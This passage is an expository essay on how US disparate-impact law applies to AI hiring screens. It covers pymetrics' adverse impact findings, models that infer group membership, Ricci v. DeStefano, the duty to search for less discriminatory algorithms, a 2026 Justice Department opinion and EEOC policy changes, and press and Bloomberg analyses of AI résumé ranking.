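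Pymetrics took this general approach. It trained its models to limit gaps between groups and gave the finished models only gameplay data. It published the code of its bias tests, but outsiders don't know exactly how it adjusted the models. Its models still showed adverse impact against Black applicants for 82 positions. One possible reason is that applicants differ from the people in the vendor's test data. A model can also have a small gap in the test data by chance, and choosing the model with the smallest gap makes this more likely.

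A screen can also have balanced pass rates and still predict job performance poorly. Under the federal guidelines, an employer doesn't have to show that a test predicts job performance unless the test has adverse impact, so a vendor that gets every pass-rate ratio above 0.8 removes the legal reason to check. A model that judged men accurately and women at random could pass half of each group. The women it passed would be more likely than the men to fail at the job, which could reinforce the prejudice that the vendor was trying to avoid.

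### How a blind model can reorder people

A vendor can make equal pass rates across groups part of the model's training instead of removing features by hand. Training then produces the most accurate rule it can find that keeps the rates close together, without using group membership as an input. *Does mitigating ML's impact disparity require treatment disparity?* (Lipton, Chouldechova and McAuley, 2017) showed that such a model may give weight to features unrelated to the job because they help predict group membership.

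They simulated an employer that had always hired on experience. The men averaged 11 years of it and the women five, and the women tended to have longer hair. The trained model nearly equalized hiring rates by favoring long hair. The same thing happens in this smaller example, with ten applicants and four places:

| Applicant | Years of experience | Hair | Experience only | Long hair counts as six extra years | Separate cutoffs: 14 for men, 11 for women |
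|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Man 1 | 15 | Short | Pass | Pass | Pass |
| Man 2 | 14 | Short | Pass | Fail | Pass |
| Man 3 | 13 | Short | Pass | Fail | Fail |
| Man 4 | 10 | Long | Fail | Pass | Fail |
| Man 5 | 5 | Short | Fail | Fail | Fail |
| Woman 1 | 12 | Short | Pass | Fail | Pass |
| Woman 2 | 11 | Long | Fail | Pass | Pass |
| Woman 3 | 9 | Long | Fail | Pass | Fail |
| Woman 4 | 6 | Long | Fail | Fail | Fail |
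| Woman 5 | 4 | Short | Fail | Fail | Fail |
| **Average experience of those who pass** | | | **13.5** | **11.25** | **13** |

Judged on experience alone, three men and one woman pass. A model that uses only experience and hair length can pass two men and two women by adding six years to the experience of anyone with long hair. Pass rates are then equal, and changing the sex on an application would not change its result. But the most experienced woman now fails because her hair is short, while two women with less experience pass. Similarly, a long-haired man with 10 years of experience passes, while a short-haired man with 14 years fails.

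Separate cutoffs also pass two men and two women, but they keep the order within each sex and give up much less experience. Lipton and colleagues proved more generally that, for any given pair of pass rates, the most accurate rule takes the people in each group who are most likely to do well, which amounts to a separate cutoff for each group. The proof assumes that the employer knows everyone's true chances of doing well, whereas real models only estimate them. Section 703(l) forbids separate cutoffs, which in the example reject a man with 13 years of experience and pass a woman with 11.

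The proof also implies that excluding an applicant's group from the inputs may make a model blind to it only formally. If the other features reveal the group completely, a flexible enough model can still infer it and apply separate cutoffs.

The effect was smaller in real data. Lipton and colleagues used about 9,000 applications to a master's program in computer science. The program had admitted men and women at nearly the same rate, so they created a bias by relabeling a quarter of the admitted women as rejected. They then trained one model normally and another to equalize the rates without seeing sex. In the half of the data set aside for testing, 43 people passed the first model but failed the second. Five of them were women whose other features resembled those of male applicants. The second model raised the impact ratio from 0.71 to 0.78 but could not raise it further. Separate cutoffs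 for men and women could raise it to nearly 1.00, with less than a 1% loss of accuracy.

The admissions model had more realistic stand-ins for sex than hair length. *Algorithmic Fairness from a Non-ideal Perspective* (2020) notes that this kind of model can favor applicants in subfields that more women have chosen, such as human-computer interaction, over those in male-dominated ones, such as machine learning. A woman who wants to study machine learning would then be at a disadvantage because few women had chosen it before her. The paper warns that this incentive to avoid male-dominated subfields could worsen the injustice the model is supposed to reduce.

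Later work also disagrees about whether this counts as disparate treatment in law. *Are Two Heads the Same as One?* (2022) argues that a model can commit disparate treatment by acting on a race or sex it has inferred. *On the Legal Compatibility of Fairness Definitions* (2019) had doubted that the term applies to a model, because software has no intent. That view fits US law better, but the employer could still be liable, because people chose to train the model for equal pass rates and a court could examine their reasons.

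### New Haven's discarded exam

The U.S. Supreme Court's *Ricci v. DeStefano* (2009) is the leading case on an employer's reasons for closing a gap. In 2003, 118 firefighters in New Haven, Connecticut, took exams for promotion to lieutenant or captain. The city had paid a consultant $100,000 to design them. The consultant interviewed and observed officers to learn what the jobs required, and included extra minority firefighters in this research so that the exams wouldn't favor white candidates. Candidates then had three months to study. Frank Ricci, who has dyslexia, said he studied eight to 13 hours a day and spent more than $1,000 on study materials and on paying a neighbor to record them.

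| Exam | Group | Took it | Passed | Pass rate | Impact ratio | *z*, compared with white candidates |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lieutenant | White | 43 | 25 | 58.1% | | |
| Lieutenant | Black | 19 | 6 | 31.6% | 0.54 | 1.9 |
| Lieutenant | Hispanic | 15 | 3 | 20.0% | 0.34 | 2.5 |
| Captain | White | 25 | 16 | 64.0% | | |
| Captain | Black | 8 | 3 | 37.5% | 0.59 | 1.3 |
| Captain | Hispanic | 8 | 3 | 37.5% | 0.59 | 1.3 |

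All four ratios are far below 0.8, although so few people took the exams that only one gap is statistically significant by the test described earlier. The rankings mattered even more than the pass rates, because the city had to fill each vacancy from the top three scorers on the list. Only ten people were therefore eligible for the eight open lieutenant jobs, all of them white. Seven white and two Hispanic candidates were eligible for the seven captain jobs.

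Some firefighters threatened to sue if the city used the test results, and others threatened to sue if it didn't. The city threw the results out and promoted nobody. White and Hispanic firefighters who would probably have been promoted sued for disparate treatment. A trial judge ruled against them, reasoning that the city had treated everyone alike because they all took the same test and nobody's result counted.

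The Supreme Court reversed that ruling by five votes to four. It found that the city had rejected the results "solely because the higher scoring candidates were white," and that good intentions did not change this. The justices then considered what legal justification the city needed. The firefighters argued that avoiding disparate impact could never justify intentional discrimination, or at least that the employer must actually have broken disparate-impact law. The city argued that a good-faith fear of breaking that law should be enough. The Court chose a standard between these positions, under which an employer may take such a race-based step only if it has a "strong basis in evidence" that it would otherwise be liable for disparate impact.

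A gap in pass rates doesn't meet this standard, because it is only the first step of a disparate-impact case. The city also needed strong evidence either that the exams were not job-related or that it had refused an equally valid alternative with a smaller gap. It had neither. One witness said that a different weighting of the written and oral parts would have made Black candidates eligible, but the city couldn't show that this weighting would identify good officers equally well. (Justice Antonin Scalia's separate opinion questioned whether disparate-impact law is constitutional at all, which the next section discusses.)

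*Ricci* was a case of disparate treatment that a paired test would have missed. If one high-scoring white firefighter had been Black, the city would still have discarded his result along with everyone else's. So an employer can't defend a change to its screen just by showing that the new version treats identical applications identically, and may also have to explain why it made the change.

Timing also matters. The Court stressed that the firefighters had relied on the exam when they prepared for it, and it said that employers may still consider, before giving a test, how to design it to be fair to all races. An employer that scores 500 applicants, sees a racial gap and rescores them with another model to improve the racial balance is in much the same position as New Haven. An employer that compares models before anyone applies is in a stronger position. Reliance may also matter less for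 a résumé screen, because applicants rarely study for months for one.

### The case for searching for a better model

*The Legal Duty to Search for Less Discriminatory Algorithms* (Black, Koepke and colleagues, 2024) argues that employers should have to make such comparisons. The argument starts from a finding in computer science that many different models can be equally accurate at the same task. These models make a similar number of mistakes, but about different people.

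Suppose 100 people from each group apply, and 50 in each would do the job well:

| | Good applicants rejected, A | Weak applicants passed, A | Good applicants rejected, B | Weak applicants passed, B | Total mistakes | Pass rates, A and B | Impact ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model X | 0 | 10 | 25 | 5 | 40 | 60% and 30% | 0.50 |
| Model Y | 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 | 40 | 50% and 50% | 1.00 |

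Both models are right about 160 of the 200 applicants. An employer that looks only at accuracy might choose X without learning that Y exists. Black and colleagues say it makes little sense to call X a business necessity when Y would work as well. They want the business-necessity defense to require employers to prove that they made a reasonable search for a less discriminatory algorithm. At present, the applicant usually has to find the alternative without access to the data or the model.

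The search can't remove every gap. A model that makes few mistakes has few to redistribute, and any gap that reflects real differences in who can do the job will remain. Black and colleagues expect a determined search to almost always find some improvement, but they don't promise a large one.

The article's main practical example comes from lending. Upstart, an online lender, agreed to let an independent monitor examine its model, which approved Black applicants at a lower rate than white ones. The monitor tried different combinations of inputs and training settings, and found several alternatives with smaller gaps. It counted a model as equally good if its performance fell within the margin of uncertainty around the original's. Upstart rejected this standard, saying the alternative would make its predictions unacceptably less accurate, and the two sides never agreed. Two of the article's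 authors had advised the NAACP Legal Defense Fund, a civil rights group that was a party to the arrangement. The case is good evidence that a search can find alternatives with smaller gaps. It also suggests that lawsuits over hiring models will depend on how much accuracy an alternative can lose and still count as equally good.

### Is choosing the fairer model disparate treatment?

An employer that chooses Model Y over Model X because of its racial effects is taking race into account. Some group A applicants who would have passed under X will fail under Y, and they could argue, as the New Haven firefighters did, that they lost their chance because of race.

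Black and colleagues answer this in *Less Discriminatory Algorithms* (2024), the longer version of their article. Model Y doesn't use anyone's race to make a decision. Because X was no more accurate than Y, nobody had a legitimate expectation that the employer would use X. *Ricci* also allows employers to consider fairness when they design a test. Black and colleagues are more cautious about training a model to equalize pass rates, the method that Lipton and colleagues studied, and say that it "may raise legal concerns".

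In *Race-Aware Algorithms* (2022), Kim, who also co-wrote the 2024 articles, thinks courts should first ask whether taking race into account in building a model is discrimination at all. Other scholars had assumed it was, and had tried to justify it as affirmative action. Kim's reason is that the law permits many decisions that people make with race in mind. An employer that recruits at more colleges to attract Black applicants, for example, is not discriminating against the white applicants who then face more competition.

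In *Antidiscrimination Law in an AI-Pervaded World*, Banks, Charles and colleagues (2026) think the Supreme Court might not accept this distinction. In *Louisiana v. Callais*, decided in April 2026, the Court narrowed a part of the Voting Rights Act that Congress had written to cover discriminatory results, and focused it on present-day intentional discrimination. Banks and colleagues think the Constitution should allow efforts to reduce racial gaps, but they fear that the same reasoning, combined with *Ricci*, could make it unlawful to retrain or replace a hiring model to narrow one. In June, the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel concluded, in an opinion that doesn't bind courts, that the EEOC's disparate-impact guidelines are unconstitutional, partly because they push employers toward race-based decisions.

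Like Model Y, the replacement model in their example is less unequal, but it is also less accurate than the model it replaces. A rejected applicant could therefore say that the employer gave up a better screen for racial balance. He can't say that about Model Y, and if the employer chose it before anyone applied, *Ricci* as written seems to favor the employer. But the Court could extend its recent reasoning to any choice made because of race, and then equal accuracy might not help.

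In the meantime, a careful employer's records could help applicants from either group make a case against it. If the employer found Model Y but kept Model X, an applicant from group B could use the test results to show that it refused a less discriminatory alternative. If it switched to Model Y, an applicant from group A could use the same results to help show that it switched because of race.

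## Is an unequal result a wrong in itself or a sign of intent?

An employer that finds Model Y but keeps using Model X rejects more people from group B than it needs to. If the employer means no harm, whether this is wrong depends on why the law addresses unequal results.

Lawyers give two answers. On the barrier reading, a requirement that excludes more of one group and does nothing for the business is wrong whatever the employer intended, because it keeps people out of jobs they could have done. On the evidential reading, an unequal result matters only as evidence of intent. Few employers admit to discriminating, so a pointless requirement that excludes one race may be a cover for it.

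In *Griggs*, the Supreme Court treated an unnecessary barrier to employment as a wrong in itself, and Duke Power lost even though the appeals court had found no intent to discriminate. The federal government now favors treating an unequal result as a possible sign of intent.

### From one justice's concurrence to federal policy

The current argument for the evidential reading goes back to Justice Antonin Scalia's concurrence in *Ricci*, the case about New Haven's discarded promotion exam. Scalia agreed that the city had broken the law, but thought the Court was putting off the harder question of whether Title VII's disparate-impact provisions are constitutional. The federal government may not discriminate by race, and in his view it may not make employers do so either. He wrote that disparate-impact law puts "a racial thumb on the scales" because it makes employers look at the racial results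 of their policies and act on them.

Scalia mentioned that courts could save the law by treating disparate impact as "an evidentiary tool" to "smoke out" intentional discrimination. But he doubted that Title VII fit this description, because it gives employers no good-faith defense.

In 2015 the Court decided in *Inclusive Communities* that federal housing law also covers disparate impact. The majority warned that liability based on a statistical gap alone could raise "serious constitutional questions", and listed safeguards to prevent such liability.

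President Trump's Executive Order 14281, issued in April 2025, went much further. Crowell & Moring's *DOJ Guidance Backs Away From Disparate Impact Liability* (2026) quotes its aim of eliminating disparate-impact liability "in all contexts to the maximum degree possible." A Justice Department press release quotes the order's claim that such liability creates "a near insurmountable presumption" of discrimination wherever groups' outcomes differ. That claim overstates the law, which lets employers justify such differences.

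In February 2026 Andrea Lucas, the chair of the EEOC, asked the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel, which advises federal agencies on the law, whether Title VII's disparate-impact provisions were constitutional as the EEOC applied them. On June 9 the Office concluded in *Constitutionality of Disparate-Impact Liability Under Title VII* (2026) that the EEOC's guidelines were unconstitutional, but that Title VII itself could be constitutional if courts and agencies read it narrowly.

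### The opinion's argument

The argument has three steps:

1. The Constitution guarantees equal treatment, not equal outcomes.
2. Liability for effects alone pushes employers to make decisions by race, and the government may not push others to do what the Constitution forbids it to do itself.
3. When a statute allows more than one reading, lawyers should choose one that keeps it constitutional. Title VII must therefore reach only practices that reflect "a significant likelihood of intentional discrimination."

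The model for the last step is *Louisiana v. Callais*, in which the Supreme Court read part of the Voting Rights Act as imposing liability only when the circumstances strongly suggest intent. The Office of Legal Counsel applies the same approach to hiring, through three limits:

| Issue | Section 703(k) of Title VII | The June 2026 opinion |
|---|---|---|
| Business necessity | The employer has to prove that the practice is job-related and necessary | The practice only has to be a reasonable way to serve a valid purpose, and common requirements are presumed to be job-related |
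| Causation | The applicant has to prove that a particular practice caused the gap | The same, but the applicant must also allege specific facts showing this at the start of the case |
| Alternatives | The applicant can win by showing a less discriminatory alternative, but doesn't need one if the employer can't justify the practice | The applicant always needs an alternative, and it has to work just as well without costing more |

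The limit on causation would change the least. Judge Lin dismissed Derek Mobley's first complaint against Workday partly because it didn't identify what he was challenging. The other two limits would change a great deal.

None of this requires an applicant to prove what anyone was thinking. A manager who requires a forklift license for a filing job could lose even if he did it out of habit, because the license has no plausible connection to the work. Dropping the requirement would be an alternative that costs nothing.

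The two readings disagree most about requirements that sound sensible but haven't been tested. Suppose an employer requires a high school diploma for the same filing job, and 80% of group A and 50% of group B have one. Nobody has checked whether graduates file any better. On the barrier reading, the employer loses unless it can prove that they do. Under the opinion, the diploma requirement is presumed to be job-related, and the applicant would need evidence that another way of choosing clerks works equally well.

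### Equal treatment and equal outcomes

Few lawyers would dispute the first premise as a statement about the Constitution. The Supreme Court settled the point in *Washington v. Davis* (1976). Black applicants to the Washington, D.C. police force had failed a verbal test much more often than white applicants, but the Court found no constitutional violation because nobody had shown a discriminatory purpose.

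But Congress can forbid more than the Constitution does. In the same decision, the Court explained that applicants suing under Title VII do not have to prove a discriminatory purpose, and that an employer cannot defend a test just by showing some rational basis for it. The Office of Legal Counsel cites *Davis* only on the Constitution, although the decision's passage on Title VII contradicts the limit that the Office's opinion places on business necessity.

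The Office of Legal Counsel also argues that Title VII's text requires only equal treatment, because it forbids discrimination "because of" race, sex and the other protected traits. That was a serious argument against *Griggs* in 1971, but it has been much weaker since Congress added Section 703(k) in 1991. That section sets out when a practice is unlawful because of its disparate impact, and it does not mention motive.

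### Does the law push employers to decide by race?

There is more evidence for the second premise. New Haven, the US Employment Service and the vendors that rebuild their models until every impact ratio reaches 0.8 all acted at least partly because of the risk of disparate-impact claims or the gaps that lead to them.

The cost of defending a test adds to this pressure. An employer whose test has adverse impact can defend it with a validation study, which checks whether the test is connected to doing the job well. The Office of Legal Counsel counted the items that the Uniform Guidelines call essential in documenting such a study: 34 for a study that compares test scores with job performance, 19 for one showing that the test resembles the work, and 25 for one showing that it measures a trait the job needs. For a small employer, changing the test until its results are less unequal may be cheaper.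 This is a good reason to simplify the guidelines, but it doesn't show that employers should be free to use a test with adverse impact without proving that it relates to the job.

The Office also claims that nearly every hiring practice has a disparate impact on some group. That is surely true if any difference counts, but courts look for substantial gaps, which are less common. In the pymetrics records that Bommasani and colleagues studied, substantial gaps disadvantaged Black applicants at about one position in ten and white applicants at fewer than one in 200. Pymetrics had trained its models to limit such gaps, so the figures for ordinary tests are probably higher.

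Civil-rights lawyers dispute whether disparate-impact law pushes employers toward discrimination. Black and colleagues argue that choosing a model for its racial effects is different from treating individual applicants differently by race. On this view, disparate-treatment law already deals with employers who overreact, as New Haven did, so disparate-impact law does not need to be weakened.

The Office rejects the distinction. In its view, even a race-neutral step taken to change the racial balance is intentional discrimination against the group that loses by it. This is hard to reconcile with the opinion's own limit on alternatives. Suppose an employer using Model X discovers the equally accurate Model Y and could switch at no cost. Under the opinion, a court may infer that the employer wanted the gap if it refuses to switch, but the opinion also implies that the employer has discriminated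 against group A if it switches because of the gap.

The employer could try the "strong basis in evidence" defense from *Ricci*, but the Office of Legal Counsel points out that the Supreme Court has never decided whether that defense is constitutional. An employer that took the whole opinion seriously might prefer not to look for Model Y.

### Can the statute mean this?

The third premise works only if the text of Title VII allows the narrow reading, and the word "or" in Section 703(k) is a problem for that reading. Under that section, an applicant wins if the employer fails to justify the practice *or* refuses to adopt a less discriminatory alternative. The Office in effect reads this "or" as "and", because it lists evidence of an equally effective alternative among the "essential prerequisites to any imposition of liability."

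Congress overrode *Wards Cove* in 1991 to put the burden of proof on employers. A presumption that tests and diploma requirements are job-related would shift much of that burden back to applicants.

Other parts of the statute also separate disparate impact from intent, though less decisively. Under Section 703(k), business necessity is no defense to a claim of intentional discrimination, which would be odd if disparate impact were only a way of proving intentional discrimination. Congress also reserved compensatory and punitive damages for people who prove intent. Someone who treats disparate impact as evidence of intent can answer that a good business reason is itself evidence of an innocent motive, and that the remedy should be more limited when the proof of intent is weaker.

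*Griggs* is harder to explain away. The Office of Legal Counsel argues that there was at least a serious risk of intentional discrimination at Duke Power, given its segregated jobs and the timing of its tests. It also points to the Court's fable, in which a fox and a stork are offered milk in a vessel only one can drink from. According to the Office, whoever makes such an offer knows the other animal will go without and wants that to happen.

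The suspicion about Duke Power is reasonable, but the Court did not rely on it. The Court used the fable to explain that Congress wanted a vessel every job seeker could use. The Office's list of presumptively job-related requirements includes aptitude tests and high school graduation, the two requirements that *Griggs* struck down. If the company's untested belief that they would improve its workforce is enough, Duke Power would probably win today.

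*Callais* gives the opinion some support, since the Court narrowed a law about results. But the Office of Legal Counsel itself describes the voting law's terms as vague, whereas Section 703(k) specifies who has to prove what. The opinion also quotes a sentence about resolving a conflict with "our colorblind Constitution" from a June 2026 order in another voting case, but the Office added the sentence's reference to Title VII in brackets.

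The evidential reading is therefore a weak account of the statute Congress passed. It could still become the law, because the Supreme Court has the last word on whether the second premise is right. If civil-rights lawyers use the textual replies to convince a court that Section 703(k) can't be read narrowly, and the court also accepts that liability for effects is constitutionally suspect, it might strike the section down.

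### What would follow for AI screens

Suppose a vendor trains a résumé scorer on an employer's current staff. The scorer passes 60% of group A and 30% of group B. Nobody at either company wanted the gap, and nobody has checked whether the people who pass do better work than the people who fail.

On the barrier reading, an applicant from group B has a strong case. The impact ratio is 0.5, and the employer has no proof of validity to offer. On the evidential reading, the same applicant would face trouble at every stage:

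- **Business necessity.** Looking for people who resemble successful employees sounds reasonable, so the employer may not need to show that it works.
- **Causation.** The employer can blame the skills listed in its job posting, or differences between the applicants, and only the vendor has the data to test these explanations.
- **Alternatives.** The applicant would have to find something like Model Y without access to the model. The opinion adds that an alternative isn't enough if its cost or effectiveness is "reasonably debatable". A dispute like the one between Upstart and its monitor would therefore favor the company.

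If an unequal result matters only as a sign of intent, a vendor that did not intend to discriminate could escape liability even with a large gap between groups and no evidence that its product works. Inferring a motive from a gap is also least reliable with software, because the gap may reflect only what was in the records the model learned from. Software has no motives, so a doctrine that uses gaps to detect bad motives will miss most of what can go wrong with it.

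The evidential reading would also greatly weaken former EEOC chair Charlotte Burrows's principle that employers are responsible for discrimination their technology automates. If a model learned a gap without being instructed to, there may be no discrimination under that reading, so applying the principle to such a gap depends on the barrier reading.

The narrow reading has benefits for employers, and possibly for some applicants. The Office of Legal Counsel argues that the cost of validation discourages employers from trying new ways to hire. A new screen may well produce a smaller gap between groups than the interviews or cognitive tests it replaces, as pymetrics said of its games. But a rule that never requires employers to prove a screen works protects useless screens as well as good ones, and gives vendors little legal reason to find out which kind they have built.

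Paired tests would become more valuable. Suppose a test shows that the résumé scorer takes five points off for names common among Black people, and that this lowers Black applicants' pass rate. A claim based on that test could meet all three of the opinion's limits: the test shows that the software caused the difference, no employer has a plausible business reason to penalize a name, and hiding names is a cheap alternative. A claim based on pass rates alone would probably fail, so an applicant would need evidence of differential treatment to win a disparate impact case.

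Age claims would be the exception. The Office says in a footnote that it isn't addressing them, because the Constitution restricts distinctions by age much less than distinctions by race. The nationwide group of older applicants in *Mobley v. Workday* could therefore continue even if a court adopted the opinion in full, while Mobley's race claim would be hard to sustain. At present, employers can defend against the age claim more easily than the race claim.

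### What had changed by December 2026

The opinion doesn't change Title VII. It binds only the EEOC, according to *The Death of Disparate Impact*, a note by the law firm Epstein Becker Green. Judges don't have to follow it, but Crowell & Moring, another law firm, expects employers to use the opinion's arguments in court.

Federal enforcement has changed more. Under the EEOC's revised enforcement plan, the agency is to prioritize disparate-treatment lawsuits and keep disparate-impact theories out of its investigations as far as possible, according to Mondaq's *Equal Employment Opportunity Commission Releases Revised National Enforcement Plan*. The agency still sues employers. Littler (2026), a law firm that represents employers, counted about 97 lawsuits on substantive issues in the year to September 2026, close to the previous year's number. But the EEOC is unlikely to sue on behalf of an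 applicant whose only evidence is a gap in pass rates.

In August the Federal Trade Commission, which polices unfair business practices, also gave up discrimination cases based on disparate impact, as reported in Law360's *FTC Abandons Disparate Impact For Discrimination Cases*.

The EEOC has also begun to withdraw its written guidance. In July it rescinded its 1979 guidelines on affirmative action, according to the law firm Ogletree. On October 28 it voted two to one to drop its 2012 guidance on arrest and conviction records, with Commissioner Kalpana Kotagal dissenting (Colvin, 2026, *EEOC votes to rescind Obama-era conviction and arrest record guidance*). That guidance had warned employers that rejecting people with criminal records could have a disparate impact by race. The change took effect immediately, but the EEOC said employers did not have to abandon lawful practices they had adopted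 because of the guidance.

The Uniform Guidelines, which contain the four-fifths rule, were apparently still in force in early December, and no final rule seems to have followed the White House review that Law360 reported. But the Office of Personnel Management, which sets hiring rules for federal jobs, had already removed references to the guidelines from its regulations on July 31, according to NT Lakis' *OPM Removes Uniform Guidelines References from Federal Hiring Regulations*.

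Withdrawing the four-fifths rule would matter less in court than it might seem. The EEOC notes that it can make binding rules under Title VII only on procedure, recordkeeping and reporting. Its views on what counts as adverse impact were always advice that courts could follow or reject. Employers would also lose guidance on what kind of validation study the agency will accept.

HRCI's *Regulatory Agendas Released* (2026) reports that the EEOC also intends to propose dropping the guidelines' requirements that employers keep records showing a selection procedure's impact. This plan has received less notice but could do more harm to private lawsuits, because an employer that stopped recording applicants' race or sex would have no pass rates by race or sex for a plaintiff to demand.

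A separate proposal would end the annual reports in which larger employers break down their workforce by race and sex. The EEOC has collected them since 1966 and used them to guide its enforcement priorities and inform some investigations, according to *US civil rights agency moves to end demographic data collection after 60 years* (Olson and Savage, 2026). Lucas argued that the reports may encourage employers to discriminate in order to diversify. Kotagal, who voted against the proposal, said it would cripple the agency's ability to protect workers. The reports can show which employers have a workforce unusual enough to investigate, much as the driver figures did in *Teamsters*, but they can't show whether a screen has adverse impact because they cover employees, not applicants.

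Private plaintiffs can still bring disparate-impact claims under Title VII, and the opinion does not change state law, as National Law Review's *DOJ Concludes EEOC Disparate-Impact Guidelines Violate the Constitution* (2026) points out. An employer in California, Illinois or New Jersey that stopped checking its pass rates because of the opinion could still be liable under that state's rules on hiring software.

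State rules would survive a Supreme Court decision that only reinterpreted Title VII, but they might not survive a ruling that liability for effects is itself unconstitutional, because equal protection binds states as well as the federal government.

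## Why public arguments slide from one to the other

Bommasani and colleagues reported adverse impact in pymetrics' screens, but added that adverse impact does not necessarily make an employer's conduct illegal. After the study became public in May 2026, some people cited it as proof that hiring software discriminates by race, and others dismissed it for lacking that proof.

### From "adverse impact" to "discriminated"

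The paper reports adverse impact against Black applicants at 10.62% of positions, then adds in a footnote that Kline, Rose and Walters found discrimination against distinctively Black names at 7% of positions. The 7% comes from an experiment that gave different names to applicants who were equally qualified on average. The 10.62% comes from real applicants whose qualifications the researchers didn't know, so it could be high even if pymetrics treated everyone alike. Because the two figures appear together, a reader could easily take them as measurements of the same thing.

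In Stanford HAI's announcement of the study, the five researchers wrote that the AI "discriminated against their racial group" at positions to which 26% of Black and 15% of Asian applicants had applied. In the paper, those figures are shares of applications. The shares of applicants were higher, at 30.70% and 18.53%, so the announcement understated the problem. The researchers also changed "adverse impact" to "discriminated," which makes the problem look worse because many readers will take it to mean that the software marked people down for being Black or Asian.

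The announcement also claims that hiring tools "increase racial bias". To know that, the researchers would have had to compare pymetrics with whatever the same employers would otherwise have used, and they had no such comparison.

Press coverage followed the same day. The business magazine Fortune published Lichtenberg (2026), *Largest study of AI hiring algorithms to date finds ‘clear racial disparities’*, and the trade site eWeek published Curry (2026), *Stanford Study*. A publisher for human resources staff ran Teachout (2026), *Study Finds Extensive Racial Bias by AI Hiring Tools*. The OECD's database of AI incidents also has an entry on the study, *Study Finds Racial Bias in AI Hiring Algorithms* (2026). An AI system wrote the entry's summary, and the OECD warns that the database does not represent its official views.

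| Source | Wording | What the researchers found |
|---|---|---|
| Lichtenberg, headline | "over 25% of Black applicants tainted by bias" | 25.87% of applications, as the article itself explains |
| Curry | AI systems are "increasing the rate" at which Black and Asian candidates fail | No comparison with hiring without AI |
| Teachout | "the most popular AI platforms routinely discriminate against racial minorities" | Adverse impact against Black applicants at 82 of 772 positions, all screened by one vendor |
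| OECD | Over 25% of Black applicants "faced adverse outcomes" | Many of the applications behind this figure passed |

A later article, Stanford University's *AI hiring tools show racial bias*, moves between the two meanings. It correctly describes the four-fifths rule as a red flag for potential discrimination, and quotes Dan Jurafsky, one of the researchers, as saying they don't know what is causing the disparities. But it also says the algorithms "were making racially biased decisions".

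### The argument on Hacker News

In June, sizzle posted the announcement to the technology forum Hacker News under the title *AI Hiring Tools Yield Racial Bias and Systemic Rejection*, which omits the word "can" from the original. One commenter objected that "systemic bias" means differential treatment but was being used to describe unequal outcomes. The commenter pointed out that the study had found different pass rates, but not different treatment of otherwise identical applications.

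That is correct. Someone replied that these terms have well-defined meanings in their field, and that academic papers should aim for precision rather than adapt to the general public. This is a good defense of the paper, which defines adverse impact exactly, but it works less well for the announcement, which the researchers wrote for a wider audience.

Other defenders got the study wrong. In the discussion of Stanford HAI's announcement, one said that the researchers had compared made-up résumés that differed only in the name, which would have been the evidence the critics said was missing. The made-up applications actually came from the 2022 experiment by Kline, Rose and Walters, and Bommasani and colleagues used them only to check how often the same applicant fails everywhere. Another commenter noticed the mistake.

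The announcement's example of pooling misled a different reader. It describes a tool that often recommends Black applicants for warehouse jobs but rarely for finance jobs, so the two patterns cancel out. The reader wondered whether a bias against a group in one field must mean a bias in its favor somewhere else. It need not, because the pymetrics gaps disappeared mostly when pooling averaged them with hundreds of positions without a large gap.

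### Bloomberg's test of GPT-3.5

The pymetrics announcement described a pass-rate gap in the language of differential treatment. In 2024, Bloomberg reporters judged evidence of differential treatment by a standard meant for pass rates.

Bloomberg reporters used GPT-4 to write eight nearly identical résumés for each of four jobs, according to *Analyzing OpenAI's GPT for Racial and Gender Bias* (2024), the notes published with the data. They gave each résumé a name associated with one of eight groups, such as Black women or Asian men. They then shuffled the résumés and asked GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 to rank them, repeating this about 1,000 times for each job. For a software engineering job, names associated with Black women came first 11% of the time, 36% less often than those of the most successful group. FlowingData's *Racial bias in OpenAI GPT resume rankings* (2024) quotes Bloomberg's conclusion,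 based on the four-fifths rule, that GPT-3.5's preferences "would fail benchmarks used to assess job discrimination".

The rule suits this experiment badly because regulators wrote it for real applicants, whose qualifications differ. When the résumés are equally good, there is no reason to overlook a gap because it is smaller than a fifth. In Gao and colleagues' audit, GPT-3.5-turbo easily satisfied the rule while treating identical applications differently.

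The rule can also raise a false alarm here because it doesn't account for chance. Suppose a program ignored the names and picked the top résumé at random. Over 1,000 rankings, each of the eight groups would come first about 125 times. But in about two-thirds of such experiments, the program would fail the rule because at least one group came first less than four-fifths as often as the group that came first most often.

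Lerner made a similar objection in *Refuting Bloomberg's analysis* and ran significance tests on Bloomberg's data. Lerner writes for interviewing.io, which sells practice interviews to software engineers. The differences between groups were statistically significant for GPT-3.5 in two of the four jobs (financial analyst and human resources specialist) and for GPT-4 in none. Because the groups combine race and sex, a significant difference might reflect a preference for women rather than a racial preference.

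These results don't support the claim in the rest of Lerner's title that ChatGPT "isn't racist". GPT-3.5 showed significant differences, and Lerner concedes in a footnote that 10,000 rankings might reveal some that 1,000 did not. One null result is also puzzling. If Black women's names came first 36% less often than the best group's, random ranking would produce a gap that wide only about 1% of the time, but Lerner reports p-values of 0.47 for GPT-3.5 and 0.17 for GPT-4 on the software job. Either the two analyses used different figures or one of them contains a mistake.

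### Unequal pass rates, so unequal treatment of equals

Arguments like these often leave out a premise. Written out in full, the most common one goes:

1. The screen passes 60% of group A's applicants and 40% of group B's.
2. The two groups' applications are equally strong.
3. The screen therefore treats equally strong applications differently depending on the group.

People usually state only the first and third lines. The second is false for Rule 1 in the earlier example, because more people in A hold the certificate. It is also false for the pymetrics positions with gaps, if "strong" means scoring well on the model. The same gameplay always got the same score, so the groups must have played differently.

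Someone could instead mean that the two groups are equally able to do the job, whatever their applications look like. Suppose 50 of the 100 applicants in each group would do it well. A screen that passes only 40 people from B must reject at least 10 of the good ones, while the 60 it passes from A could include all 50. That would be a serious complaint, but it wouldn't show that the screen treats identical applications differently. To support the complaint, someone would need to know how people perform in the job, including some whom the screen would have rejected.

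The four-fifths rule identifies gaps that need an explanation, and the employer can then try to show that the screen measures something the job requires. The rule doesn't have to assume that all races are equally qualified on average for every position, though one Hacker News commenter thought it did.

Another commenter went too far the other way, writing that a racially unequal outcome "is not evidence of racial bias". A gap can be evidence without being proof. Suppose that ten of every 100 screens mark down one group, and eight of those ten have a large gap in pass rates. Suppose also that 18 of the other 90 have a large gap for other reasons. Then 26 screens have a large gap, and eight of them, or 31%, mark down a group. Finding a large gap raises the probability of differential treatment from 10% to 31%, but most screens with such a gap still don't treat the groups differently.

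### No access to race, so no discrimination

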